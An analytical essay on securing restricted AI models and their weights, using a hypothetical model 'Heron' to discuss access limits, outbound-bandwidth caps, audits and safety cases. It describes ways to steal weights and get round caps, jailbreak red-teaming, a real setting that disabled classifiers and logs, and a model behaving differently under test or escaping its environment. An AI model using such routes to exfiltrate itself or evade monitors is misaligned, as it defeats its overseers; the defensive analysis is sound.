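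A short list of incidents is least reassuring about theft of the weights. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's protections for its weights are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that can exploit previously unknown flaws. An intelligence service that copied Heron's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the laboratory couldn't monitor the stolen copy. It could still watch for the copying itself, and use the dummy file from its penetration tests to learn how often it would notice.

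## Design analysis, formal proof and outside audits

If a spy copied Heron's weights, the laboratory might never find out, so it needs reason to think that copying them is hard even when nobody is watching. The system's design can provide that reason. A failed attack is evidence only about that attack and similar ones, but an argument from the design can also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. The argument depends on assumptions, however, and if even one is false, a thief may be able to copy the weights.

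### Fewer people and fewer connections

Least privilege is the rule that each person and program gets only the access its job requires. Suppose 400 people at the Heron laboratory can read the weights file, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it within six months. The chance of at least one leak is about 33%. If the laboratory limits access to 12 of them, the chance falls to 1.2%, and nobody has to predict how a leak would happen.

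Experts disagree about how few people should have access to a model's weights. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, its study of how to protect weights from theft. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. RAND suggests easing the conflict with software that lets staff use the weights but not easily copy them.

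*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes isolating the weights in enclaves, which are groups of machines that run only code the company has tested and signed. The enclaves are part of a larger network with no connection to the outside world, so an attacker on the internet has no direct path to the weights, whatever software flaws the attacker knows about. This holds only if the real network matches its design, which was not the case in Anthropic's evaluation incidents.

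Two-person approval guards against a single dishonest or hacked employee. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a version in which an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires after a limited time.

This works only if the second person thinks about the request. Suppose Heron's approvers accept 30% of bad requests. A dishonest engineer who can ask five approvers separately, without a refusal alarming anyone, has an 83% chance of finding one who agrees. The laboratory could measure how often approvers accept bad requests by submitting fake ones, and it could block further attempts after one refusal.

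### How long the weights take to copy

A limit on outgoing data makes large weights slow to steal. Suppose Heron's weights occupy 2 terabytes, and a device on the outgoing connection lets through at most 1 megabyte per second. Two terabytes are 2 million megabytes, so copying them out would take at least 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, however the thief got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network.

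The division is certain, but the conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The thief needs all 2 terabytes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small model's weights 16-fold with little loss of ability, which would cut the 23 days to about 35 hours.
- Every copy of the weights is behind the limit, including backups and copies at cloud companies, and nobody can carry one out on a drive.
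- The limit applies to the whole site. If 100 machines may each send 1 megabyte per second, the copying takes less than six hours.
- The thief can't change the limit. An intruder who controls a computer can switch off a limit in its software, so RAND's stricter security levels put the limit in hardware.
- Somebody notices the copying and stops it in time.

The last assumption matters most, because a limit alone only delays the thief. Brown and colleagues treat each day as a separate chance of detection. If Heron's staff have a 10% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, a thief who needs 23 days succeeds about 9% of the time, while one who needs 35 hours succeeds 86% of the time. With a daily chance of 0.1%, which Brown and colleagues assume for a careful attacker, even the 23-day theft succeeds 98% of the time. The laboratory therefore can't claim that its limit gives much protection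 until it has measured how quickly its staff notice copying.

The limit must also allow enough data through to serve customers. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average text user receives about 30 kilobytes a day, so 1 megabyte per second would serve about 2.9 million people, or only about 56,000 if each also received one picture a day. A hundred million text users would receive 3 terabytes a day, and a limit high enough to serve them would let a thief who captured the whole connection copy the weights in 16 hours.

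Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, and others considered them both ineffective and very costly. I suspect they had different services in mind. Sixty organisations that mostly receive text could work within a tight limit, but a popular public service could not. Heron offers both kinds of service from the same weights, so a tight limit on the approved organisations' copy achieves little if the public copy has a loose one.

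Two methods can reduce the conflict. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the model's answers before they leave the server, since text generally compresses better than weights do. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the answers against what the model should have produced, which gives an upper bound on how much stolen data a compromised server could hide in its answers.

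Size limits protect only large things. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can give away some of the know-how behind a model. A working exploit can also be small, so the limit will hardly slow down the criminals in the Heron claim if they get in with a stolen login and ask for one.

### Security levels for weights

RAND combined such measures into five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

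| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
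| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, formal verification of key hardware, eight layers |

Heron's claim concerns criminals with $1 million and the help of a partner's employee, so SL3 is the natural comparison. But the levels are weaker evidence than the table may suggest, because RAND based them on expert opinion and did not intend them as a standard for certification. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company also can't reach a level on the average of its security measures, because strong software security doesn't compensate for an employee who takes bribes.

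RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the security level meant to protect against the most capable states, was not yet possible. The SL5 task force wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with years of time and up to $1 billion. The draft prohibits any outside network connection, so it suits a model that a company uses internally. Under those rules, sixty customers couldn't reach Heron over the internet, and a company that sells online access to a model can't honestly claim SL5 protection for it.

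Anthropic's public claim is more modest. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted its own "ASL-3" security standard, which requires it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and insiders who have that access or can request it. The standard resembles RAND's SL3 but requires less protection against insiders. Anthropic had added more than 100 controls, but it described its limits on outgoing data as preliminary and expected them to become tight enough only over time, so it was not yet making an argument like the 23-day one.

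*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the claim fails against corporate spies at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. Anthropic requires such companies to have equivalent controls. Whether that is enough depends on how those controls work and on whether "corporate spies" includes the cloud companies' own staff. Stating whether those staff are included would make the claim easier to assess.

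Outsiders mostly have estimates of other companies' security. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts them broadly at SL3. A bank deciding whether to rely on a restriction should have better evidence than these estimates.

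### What a restriction can depend on

Design analysis can also reveal an unenforceable restriction before anybody attacks it. For example, the US government's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred all foreign nationals from accessing the models, even those who worked for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody's access.

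A request to a model arrives with a key or a login, a network address and perhaps a recognised device. None of these shows the user's nationality. Checking passports when people sign up would help only partly, because companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A foreign employee can use the model through such a tool without having an account.

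The Commerce Department relaxed the order on 26 June. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restriction then depended on a user's organisation, and Anthropic could enforce it because it can check whether a request comes from a listed organisation's account.

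A restriction can be based only on attributes that the system can check, and these are often proxies for what the company cares about.

| What the company cares about | What the system can check | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user's organisation | A key issued to that organisation | Somebody copies the key |
| The individual engineer | A login, a security key and a company device | The engineer works for somebody else as well |
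| The user's country | A network address | The user connects through a proxy |
| The user's nationality | Documents at sign-up, nothing in the request | Colleagues or agents share the account |
| An honest purpose | The wording of requests and past use | The user lies |

The Heron laboratory might announce that "only approved organisations can use the unblocked model", but its servers can enforce only that every request carries a current key and comes from a registered device. Engineers can test this weaker claim and may even be able to prove it.

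### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof is a mathematical argument about a system, written so that a computer can check every step. As a simple example, the device that limits Heron's outgoing data counts the bytes it has sent in the current second, starting from zero, and passes a packet of data only if the total would stay at or below 1 million. The count starts within the limit and each packet the device passes keeps it there, so the count never exceeds the limit in any second, for any sequence of packets.

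The proof covers every sequence, while testers could try a billion and still miss the one that causes a failure. But the proof applies only to the device as described mathematically, and that description includes just one cable. If somebody plugs in a second, the weights can leave through it even though the proof is still correct.

The best-known large example of formal proof is seL4, a kernel, which is the central part of an operating system and controls what other programs can reach. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified, assuming that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code work correctly. The project took about 20 person-years. In 2013 Murray and colleagues added a proof that seL4 can stop information from passing between programs, but it does not cover leaks through timing.

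In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the abandoned work leaves small differences in timing from which an attacker can infer secret data. The seL4 proofs remained valid, but they depended on a description of the hardware that these processors didn't match, so a computer running the proved kernel could still leak data.

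Proofs about a system's separate parts can also miss flaws in how those parts work together. Thiergart and colleagues note that current AI chips have no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations to leak data. Proving that the chip runs only authorised operations would not rule this out.

Engineers could prove several small parts of Heron's access system today:

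- **The decision to admit a request.** Amazon has done something similar for Cedar, a language for writing access rules. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe proofs that Cedar refuses access unless a rule permits it, and that a prohibition always overrides a permission. The proofs concern a mathematical version of Cedar, and engineers use extensive testing to check that the real program agrees with it.
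- **The two-person rule.** A proof could establish that the software never releases the weights without approval from two different accounts. A thief with two stolen accounts would satisfy the rule.
- **The separation of programs** on the machine that stores the keys, using a kernel like seL4.
- **The counter** in the device that limits outgoing data.

AI can now write long machine-checked proofs, so labour is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2009. Writing a specification that includes everything important is still difficult. For Heron's classifiers it may be impossible, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a dangerous request. Proof can therefore strengthen the argument about keys and weights, but it does almost nothing to rule out jailbreaks.

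### What auditors check

Somebody still has to check that the second cable isn't there. If only the laboratory checks, outsiders have to take its word.

Companies often point to certificates. In 2025 Anthropic listed SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 among its own, neither of which requires the auditor to try to steal anything. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an accounting firm examines whether the controls a company describes were suitably designed and worked over a period of months. For ISO 27001, an auditor certifies that the company has a system for assessing its information security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them regularly.

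Such audits can still find real problems. An auditor might pick 25 people who have left Heron's approved organisations and check whether the laboratory closed their accounts. This is useful evidence about whether people keep access after their authorisation ends, but as with any sample, it can miss problems. If 300 people had left and 30 of their accounts were still open, a random sample of 25 would miss all 30 about 6% of the time.

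The larger weakness is that the company decides which systems the audit covers. A certificate for its customer database is no evidence about its model weights. A SOC 2 Type 2 report also covers a past period, while the Heron claim is about the next six months.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

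Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. Under that rule, an audit of Fable 5's safeguards at launch would have lapsed within three weeks, when Anthropic added a classifier, and every later version would have needed another review. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could otherwise become a checkbox exercise. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found gaps that make this more likely: companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Without a threshold, an auditor can confirm that the company followed its procedure but not that the result was good enough.

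Two arrangements from autumn 2026 give outsiders much more than a certificate does. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members now have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

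| | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Records, staff and systems within the chosen scope | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Independence | An outside firm that the company hires | A separate non-profit, but Anthropic grants the access | Separate organisations, but OpenAI has to agree to the scope |
| Publication | The company usually decides who sees the full report | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
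| Tests the restriction itself? | Mostly checks procedures and records | Has enough access to do so | Depends on the agreed scope |

The absence of a bad audit report is stronger evidence when auditors are free to publish. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Heron's restriction has a serious weakness, and that an auditor would find it 80% of the time. If auditors publish everything they find, the absence of a bad report lowers the chance of a weakness to about 17%. If the laboratory can block nine out of ten bad reports, it lowers the chance only to 48%. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so the absence of a bad report from them is weaker evidence.

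Embedded staff could also test the controls by attacking them, which certificate auditors don't do. METR did this earlier in 2026 with Anthropic's internal monitoring. But METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its staff tend to overlook a certain kind of flaw, they may overlook it at both companies, so two favourable reports would provide less than twice the evidence of one.

Governments have started to require or encourage audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits start in 2028, so they can't support any claim about a model on sale today. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December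 2026 as part of a voluntary accord with the White House. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

Audits will therefore begin before the standards are ready. Until then, auditors could check each company against its own containment claim, if it has written one that is precise enough. How much an audit shows will depend on what the auditor does, because only reading the safety framework would count as an "audit" under both the law and the accord, as would trying to misuse a key.

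### Auditors as another way in

Every auditor with a login is another person a thief can bribe or hack. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes access that the organisation itself has approved. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe further risks in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. An evaluator who can use a model without safeguards could misuse it, and one who studies the classifiers learns of weaknesses that would help attackers if leaked. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. An auditor's notes are also unusually valuable to a thief because they collect the system's known weaknesses in one place.

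This isn't just a theoretical worry, because the group that reached Mythos Preview reportedly used the login of a contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models.

Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use. Auditors can have accounts that switch off automatically and access to only what their task requires. They can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room on site, and study some of a model's inner workings through an interface that never gives them the weights. Hurel and colleagues also recommend matching the controls to the depth of access, since reading a model's answers is much less dangerous than being able to change its weights.

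The added risk from auditors also seems small compared with the risk a company accepts from its customers. If 2,000 people at partner companies have access to a model, six auditors who are each equally likely to leak it add about 0.3% to the expected number of leaks. The auditors may have deeper access, so a leak could do more damage, but that is a reason to limit what each auditor can reach.

Outside evaluators are more likely to miss dangerous abilities when they have little time and can see only the model's answers, and even this limited access lets outsiders into the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

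The Heron laboratory could divide the work. An auditor can compare keys with staff lists, read approval logs and look for the second cable without access to the weights or the unblocked model. Only the people who test the safeguards need the unblocked model, and they don't need the list of key holders.

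## Combining the evidence in a safety case

When the auditors leave, the Heron laboratory has test reports, bounty records, monitoring results and a design analysis, mostly from people who each saw only part of the system. The laboratory has to combine their results in a safety case to judge whether criminals have more than a 5% chance of getting a working exploit from Heron in the next six months, because none of those people can answer that alone.

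### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Heron's containment claim already supplies the objective and most of the scope, but the laboratory still has to specify which version of the model and its safeguards the case covers. Readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the arguments and evidence convince them otherwise. The laboratory therefore has to prove that it followed its own security standard and explain why following it keeps the risk below 5%.

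Suppose the laboratory claims that it would stop a dishonest employee at an approved organisation before the employee obtained an exploit. Its evidence is that it staged 29 such breaches and stopped all of them in time. An argument connects this evidence to the claim: the staged breaches resembled real ones, so the laboratory would probably stop at least 90% of real ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an AI safety case template that omits this step and attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

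A defeater is a reason to doubt one of these steps, such as that real thieves might be more patient than the people who staged the breaches. The laboratory can respond by staging slower breaches or by claiming less than 90%. It can also accept the doubt as a remaining risk, but must then include that risk in the total.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why each defeater was raised, what it assumes, how much it could damage the argument and, if it was dismissed, why. It also warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A laboratory that lists 30 trivial doubts and answers them all can look thorough without having raised the serious ones.

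### From red-team hours to a level of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help people cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold *T*. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, which makes them much weaker than Heron's criminals.

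The developer first collects harmful requests that such a novice would need to make. Red teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil them, in any order, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red teamer of requests fulfilled against time spent. One person might get nothing for 40 hours, then find a jailbreak and get 30 requests fulfilled in the next five. An average of 1.5 hours per request would hide that pattern.

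Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer tests them separately. In the main test, it tells red teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second red team sets the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If the person in the example would have lost four accounts, and replacing each takes ten hours, the total rises from 45 hours to 85. Red teamers can't use illegal ways around the checks, so experts estimate how much time those would save a real attacker.

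The next step turns time into risk. Let *Q* be the number of requests per day that a novice would make to an assistant without safeguards. Then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days of evasion, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

*p*_with safeguards(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_without safeguards(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a novice needs 30 days to make 30 requests, and that evading the safeguards adds 90 days. The novice is then only as likely to have succeeded by day 120 as a novice facing no safeguards would be by day 30. Many novices will have given up by day 120, so the developer also needs to estimate how long people persist.

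| How long the novice persists | Attempts per year | Chance of success without the assistant | With the assistant, no safeguards | With the assistant and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0% | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 4 months | 25 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 5 | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.075** | **1.85** | **0.325** |

The assistant adds 0.25 successes per year with safeguards and would add almost 1.8 without them. The developer multiplies 0.25 by the expected damage per success and compares the result with *T*.

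Finally, the developer promises to keep testing after release and to respond within a month if it forecasts that the risk will exceed *T*. It can repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, but they simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass *T* because novices still needed time to finish their attempts, so a one-month response would be fast enough.

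### Which assumptions carry the weight

The risk estimate depends heavily on how long novices are assumed to persist. If ten novices per year persist for twelve months, rather than five novices, and 65 give up after one month, rather than 70, the assistant adds 0.40 successes per year instead of 0.25. The estimated risk rises by 60% even though the safeguards and the red team's results haven't changed.

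The red team must also be at least as capable as the attackers. The imaginary developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. These precautions guard well against a half-hearted test and are probably sufficient when the attackers are novices.

Two other assumptions are harder to accept. The model treats time as the only way the assistant affects risk, although an assistant might also enable something a novice could never do alone. The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, but publicity could easily attract them, and the risk would then pass the threshold in less than three months.

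The developer must also keep its promise. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June is evidence that a company can switch off a popular model, but Anthropic was obeying a government order. The hypothetical developer would have to switch off its model because of its own forecast, and at its own expense.

For several claims, including that the requests are representative and that the model's numbers are cautious, the only evidence is expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right as long as anyone who quotes the final number also gives the estimates behind it. A reader who disagrees about how long novices persist can then change that estimate and see how the final number changes.

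The one-month promise would not work for Heron, because its criminals might get their one exploit within a day. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast threats to future work. Heron's safety case must therefore rely on stopping an attack in progress.

### An illustrative case for Heron

Everything in the next table is illustrative, including the numbers. The laboratory divides its 5% among the routes by which criminals could obtain an exploit, and keeps a little for routes nobody has listed. The original claim doesn't cover what Heron does of its own accord, so the laboratory adds a separate claim that there is at most a 1% chance that Heron attacks a real outside system without being asked in the same six months.

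| Route | Allowed risk | Best evidence | Main defeater | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider gets in | 1% | Three-month attacks by two teams that had found nine of ten flaws planted in the servers | The same teams found only one of ten flaws planted in the key process, and 57 of 60 approved organisations allowed no attacks | Somebody uses a key from an unregistered device, or the laboratory adds a reseller |
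| An approved user misuses Heron or passes on access | 1.5% | 29 staged breaches, all stopped in time | Real thieves may be more patient | Staff miss a staged breach, or monitoring stops |
| Users jailbreak the public version | 1.5% | Ten failed campaigns with the criminals' budget | Ten campaigns are too few | A jailbreak completes a task that only the unblocked Heron can do, or the safeguards change |
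| Somebody steals the weights | 0.5% | A hardware limit that makes copying take 23 days, and tests of how fast staff notice copying | A forgotten copy may lie outside the limit | The laboratory stores a copy somewhere new or raises the limit, or somebody takes the dummy file |
| A route nobody listed | 0.5% | A search for further routes by outside reviewers | They may share the laboratory's blind spots | An incident fits no other row |
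| Heron acts outside its permitted environment | 1%, as a separate claim | Supervised attempts to escape from the environments in which it will run | Heron may behave differently when it detects a test | Heron contacts a forbidden system or receives new tools |

The first five allowances add up to 5%. Adding them is valid even if the routes are connected, because the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

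The laboratory must then check whether its evidence supports each allowance. For approved users, suppose it estimates a 10% chance that an employee somewhere helps a criminal group during the six months. The staged breaches support a claim that the laboratory would stop at least 90% of such attempts, so the risk is at most 10% × 10%, or 1%, which is within the allowance. But the estimated 10% chance of an attempt is a guess. If the true chance were 30%, the risk could be as high as 3%, twice the allowance.

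The jailbreak branch fails because the laboratory has ten clean red-team campaigns and would need almost 4,000 to show, from campaigns alone, that 20 criminal groups together have at most a 1.5% chance of success. That limit allows each group only about 1 chance in 1,300. The laboratory could add monitoring of public accounts to the argument. If monitoring stops 90% of successful jailbreakers before they obtain an exploit, the groups' combined chance of finding a jailbreak can be as high as 15%, but showing even that would take about 370 clean campaigns.

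So the laboratory can't honestly publish its 5% claim on this evidence. It could publish a higher figure, remove more of the dangerous ability from the public version, or state openly that the 1.5% is expert judgement. The safety case was still useful, because the laboratory now knows that another month of testing its servers would be a poor use of money.

### When several layers fail together

Risks from different routes add up, but the failure rates of safeguards on the same route can be multiplied if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a criminal has to get past an identity check, a classifier and a monitor, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time.

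Now suppose there is also a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, in which one event disables all three layers. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%

This is about 50 times the earlier figure. A fourth layer that is equally vulnerable to the common cause would lower the new figure only to 5.0%. Halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to 2.6%, so the laboratory should look for shared weaknesses before adding more layers.

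On Anthropic's platforms for outside workers, one setting disabled both the biology classifiers and their logs. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had meant the setting only for internal use. The remaining layer was the vendors' vetting of their workers, and many vendors couldn't have screened out even attackers with limited resources. Multiplying the three layers' failure rates would have given a very misleading answer, because the classifiers and logs failed together. Anthropic's February risk assessment didn't consider these platforms, so no calculation in it could have included the failure.

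The layers can also fail together because some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert who gets past each layer 90% of the time, while the others do so about 1% of the time. Each layer then fails against about 10% of attackers overall. But an expert gets past all three layers 73% of the time, so about 7.3% of all attackers succeed, rather than the 0.1% we would get by multiplying the layers' average failure rates.

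For Heron, the laboratory could ask what single event would disable both layers in each pair. The same administrator may be able to switch off the classifier and the monitor. The two may also use the same underlying AI model, so that one misleading prompt gets past both. The monitor also supports two branches of the table, so an outage would increase the risk from both dishonest employees and jailbreaks.

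### Why five clean reports may be worth one

Several clean test results are weaker evidence if the tests could all miss the same flaw. Suppose a restriction is equally likely to be flawed or sound before testing. A sound restriction always passes, and a flawed one has a 50% chance of passing any one test. Five independent clean results would lower the chance of a flaw to about 3%. But if the same firm ran all five tests, and the 50% is the chance that this firm can't recognise the flaw at all, the tests would either all miss the flaw or all catch it. Five clean results would then leave the chance of a flaw at 33%, the same as after one.

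Hiring five firms doesn't broaden the evidence if the laboratory gives them all the same scope. If that scope is 38 servers, their reports may be excellent but won't provide evidence about a contractor's laptop. Shared assumptions are harder to notice. If the same AI judge decides what counts as a dangerous answer in a red-team test, a bounty and a monitoring report, its errors affect all three. A clerk's comparison of active keys with staff lists would add more to the safety case than another report that relies on the same judge, because almost nothing that could make the judge wrong would also make the clerk wrong.

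Doubts about the steps of an argument also accumulate. The safety case outlined by Clymer and colleagues has eleven claims that aren't broken down into further claims. If a reader is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all eleven are true is about 57%. A single false claim can leave the conclusion unsupported, though it doesn't by itself make the system dangerous.

The final risk figure should account for the chance that the safety argument is wrong. Suppose the Heron laboratory calculates a 5% risk, is 80% confident in its argument, and thinks the risk would be 30% if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%. Anthropic made a similar but qualitative adjustment in August. The Next Web reports that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in cybersecurity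 evaluations, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

### What companies have published

As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have published a safety case for restricted access itself. The closest is probably the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026*. It covers the attackers, classifiers, the vetting of users who are exempt from the classifiers, bounties, the search for public universal jailbreaks, and the security of the weights. Those are most of the parts that a safety case for restricted access would need. But the chapter's overall rating is "very low but not negligible", which no test result could clearly contradict.

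The report has no such chapter on cyberattacks, the danger that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos two months later. The August report doesn't have one either, although cyber was the biggest cause of the changes in that report, according to ai.rud.is. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough to count as a core threat, but still finds the omission odd.

Anthropic published a risk assessment of Mythos Preview that covers what the model might do of its own accord inside an organisation that uses it, which is roughly the last row of the Heron table. The model's system card explains the decision not to release it generally and reports many tests, but those tests don't amount to an argument that the restriction will hold. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, disputes whether the company met its own publication rules,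 which depends partly on whether giving a model to selected partners counts as a "public deployment". If it doesn't, a company that restricts a model because it considers it more dangerous may have to explain less about it.

OpenAI's safety framework requires something closer to a safety case. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company has to compile a Safeguards Report that lists the ways a deployment could cause severe harm, matches each with safeguards, and details how well those safeguards work. An internal group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. A bank that relies on one of OpenAI's restricted models would learn much more from that report than from an announcement of access tiers.

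### The Nimrod safety case

Even a published safety case may be bad. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, a danger that dated back to design decisions made decades earlier.

The aircraft had a safety case, which contractors had completed the year before at a cost of £400,000. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the British government, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people who worked on it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the analysis as paperwork.

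This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. The 30 years were a kind of clean result, but they came partly from younger aircraft that flew less demanding missions. They also weren't entirely clean, because a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004, while the contractors were still working on the safety case.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the original manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The manufacturers had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

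An AI company that wants to sell access has a strong motive to make the same mistakes. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, but he wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who operate the equipment. For Heron, those people would include the staff who issue keys and read alerts at night. They may know that colleagues routinely dismiss a certain alert.

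He also proposed the name "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have since reviewed and rejected risk cases. Renaming safety cases probably wouldn't have made the people at the PowerPoint session read more carefully.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have measured whether safety cases make systems safer, though most practitioners consider them effective. The Nimrod disaster is evidence that a safety case can give false reassurance, but it doesn't show whether another method would have done better.

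### Starting too late

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, have a different objection. They think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its dangers throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. AI safety cases mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers couldn't make it do anything seriously harmful.

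Developers should begin the safety case before training. They should record the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and have a named person accept whatever risk remains. They should update this record until they withdraw the system.

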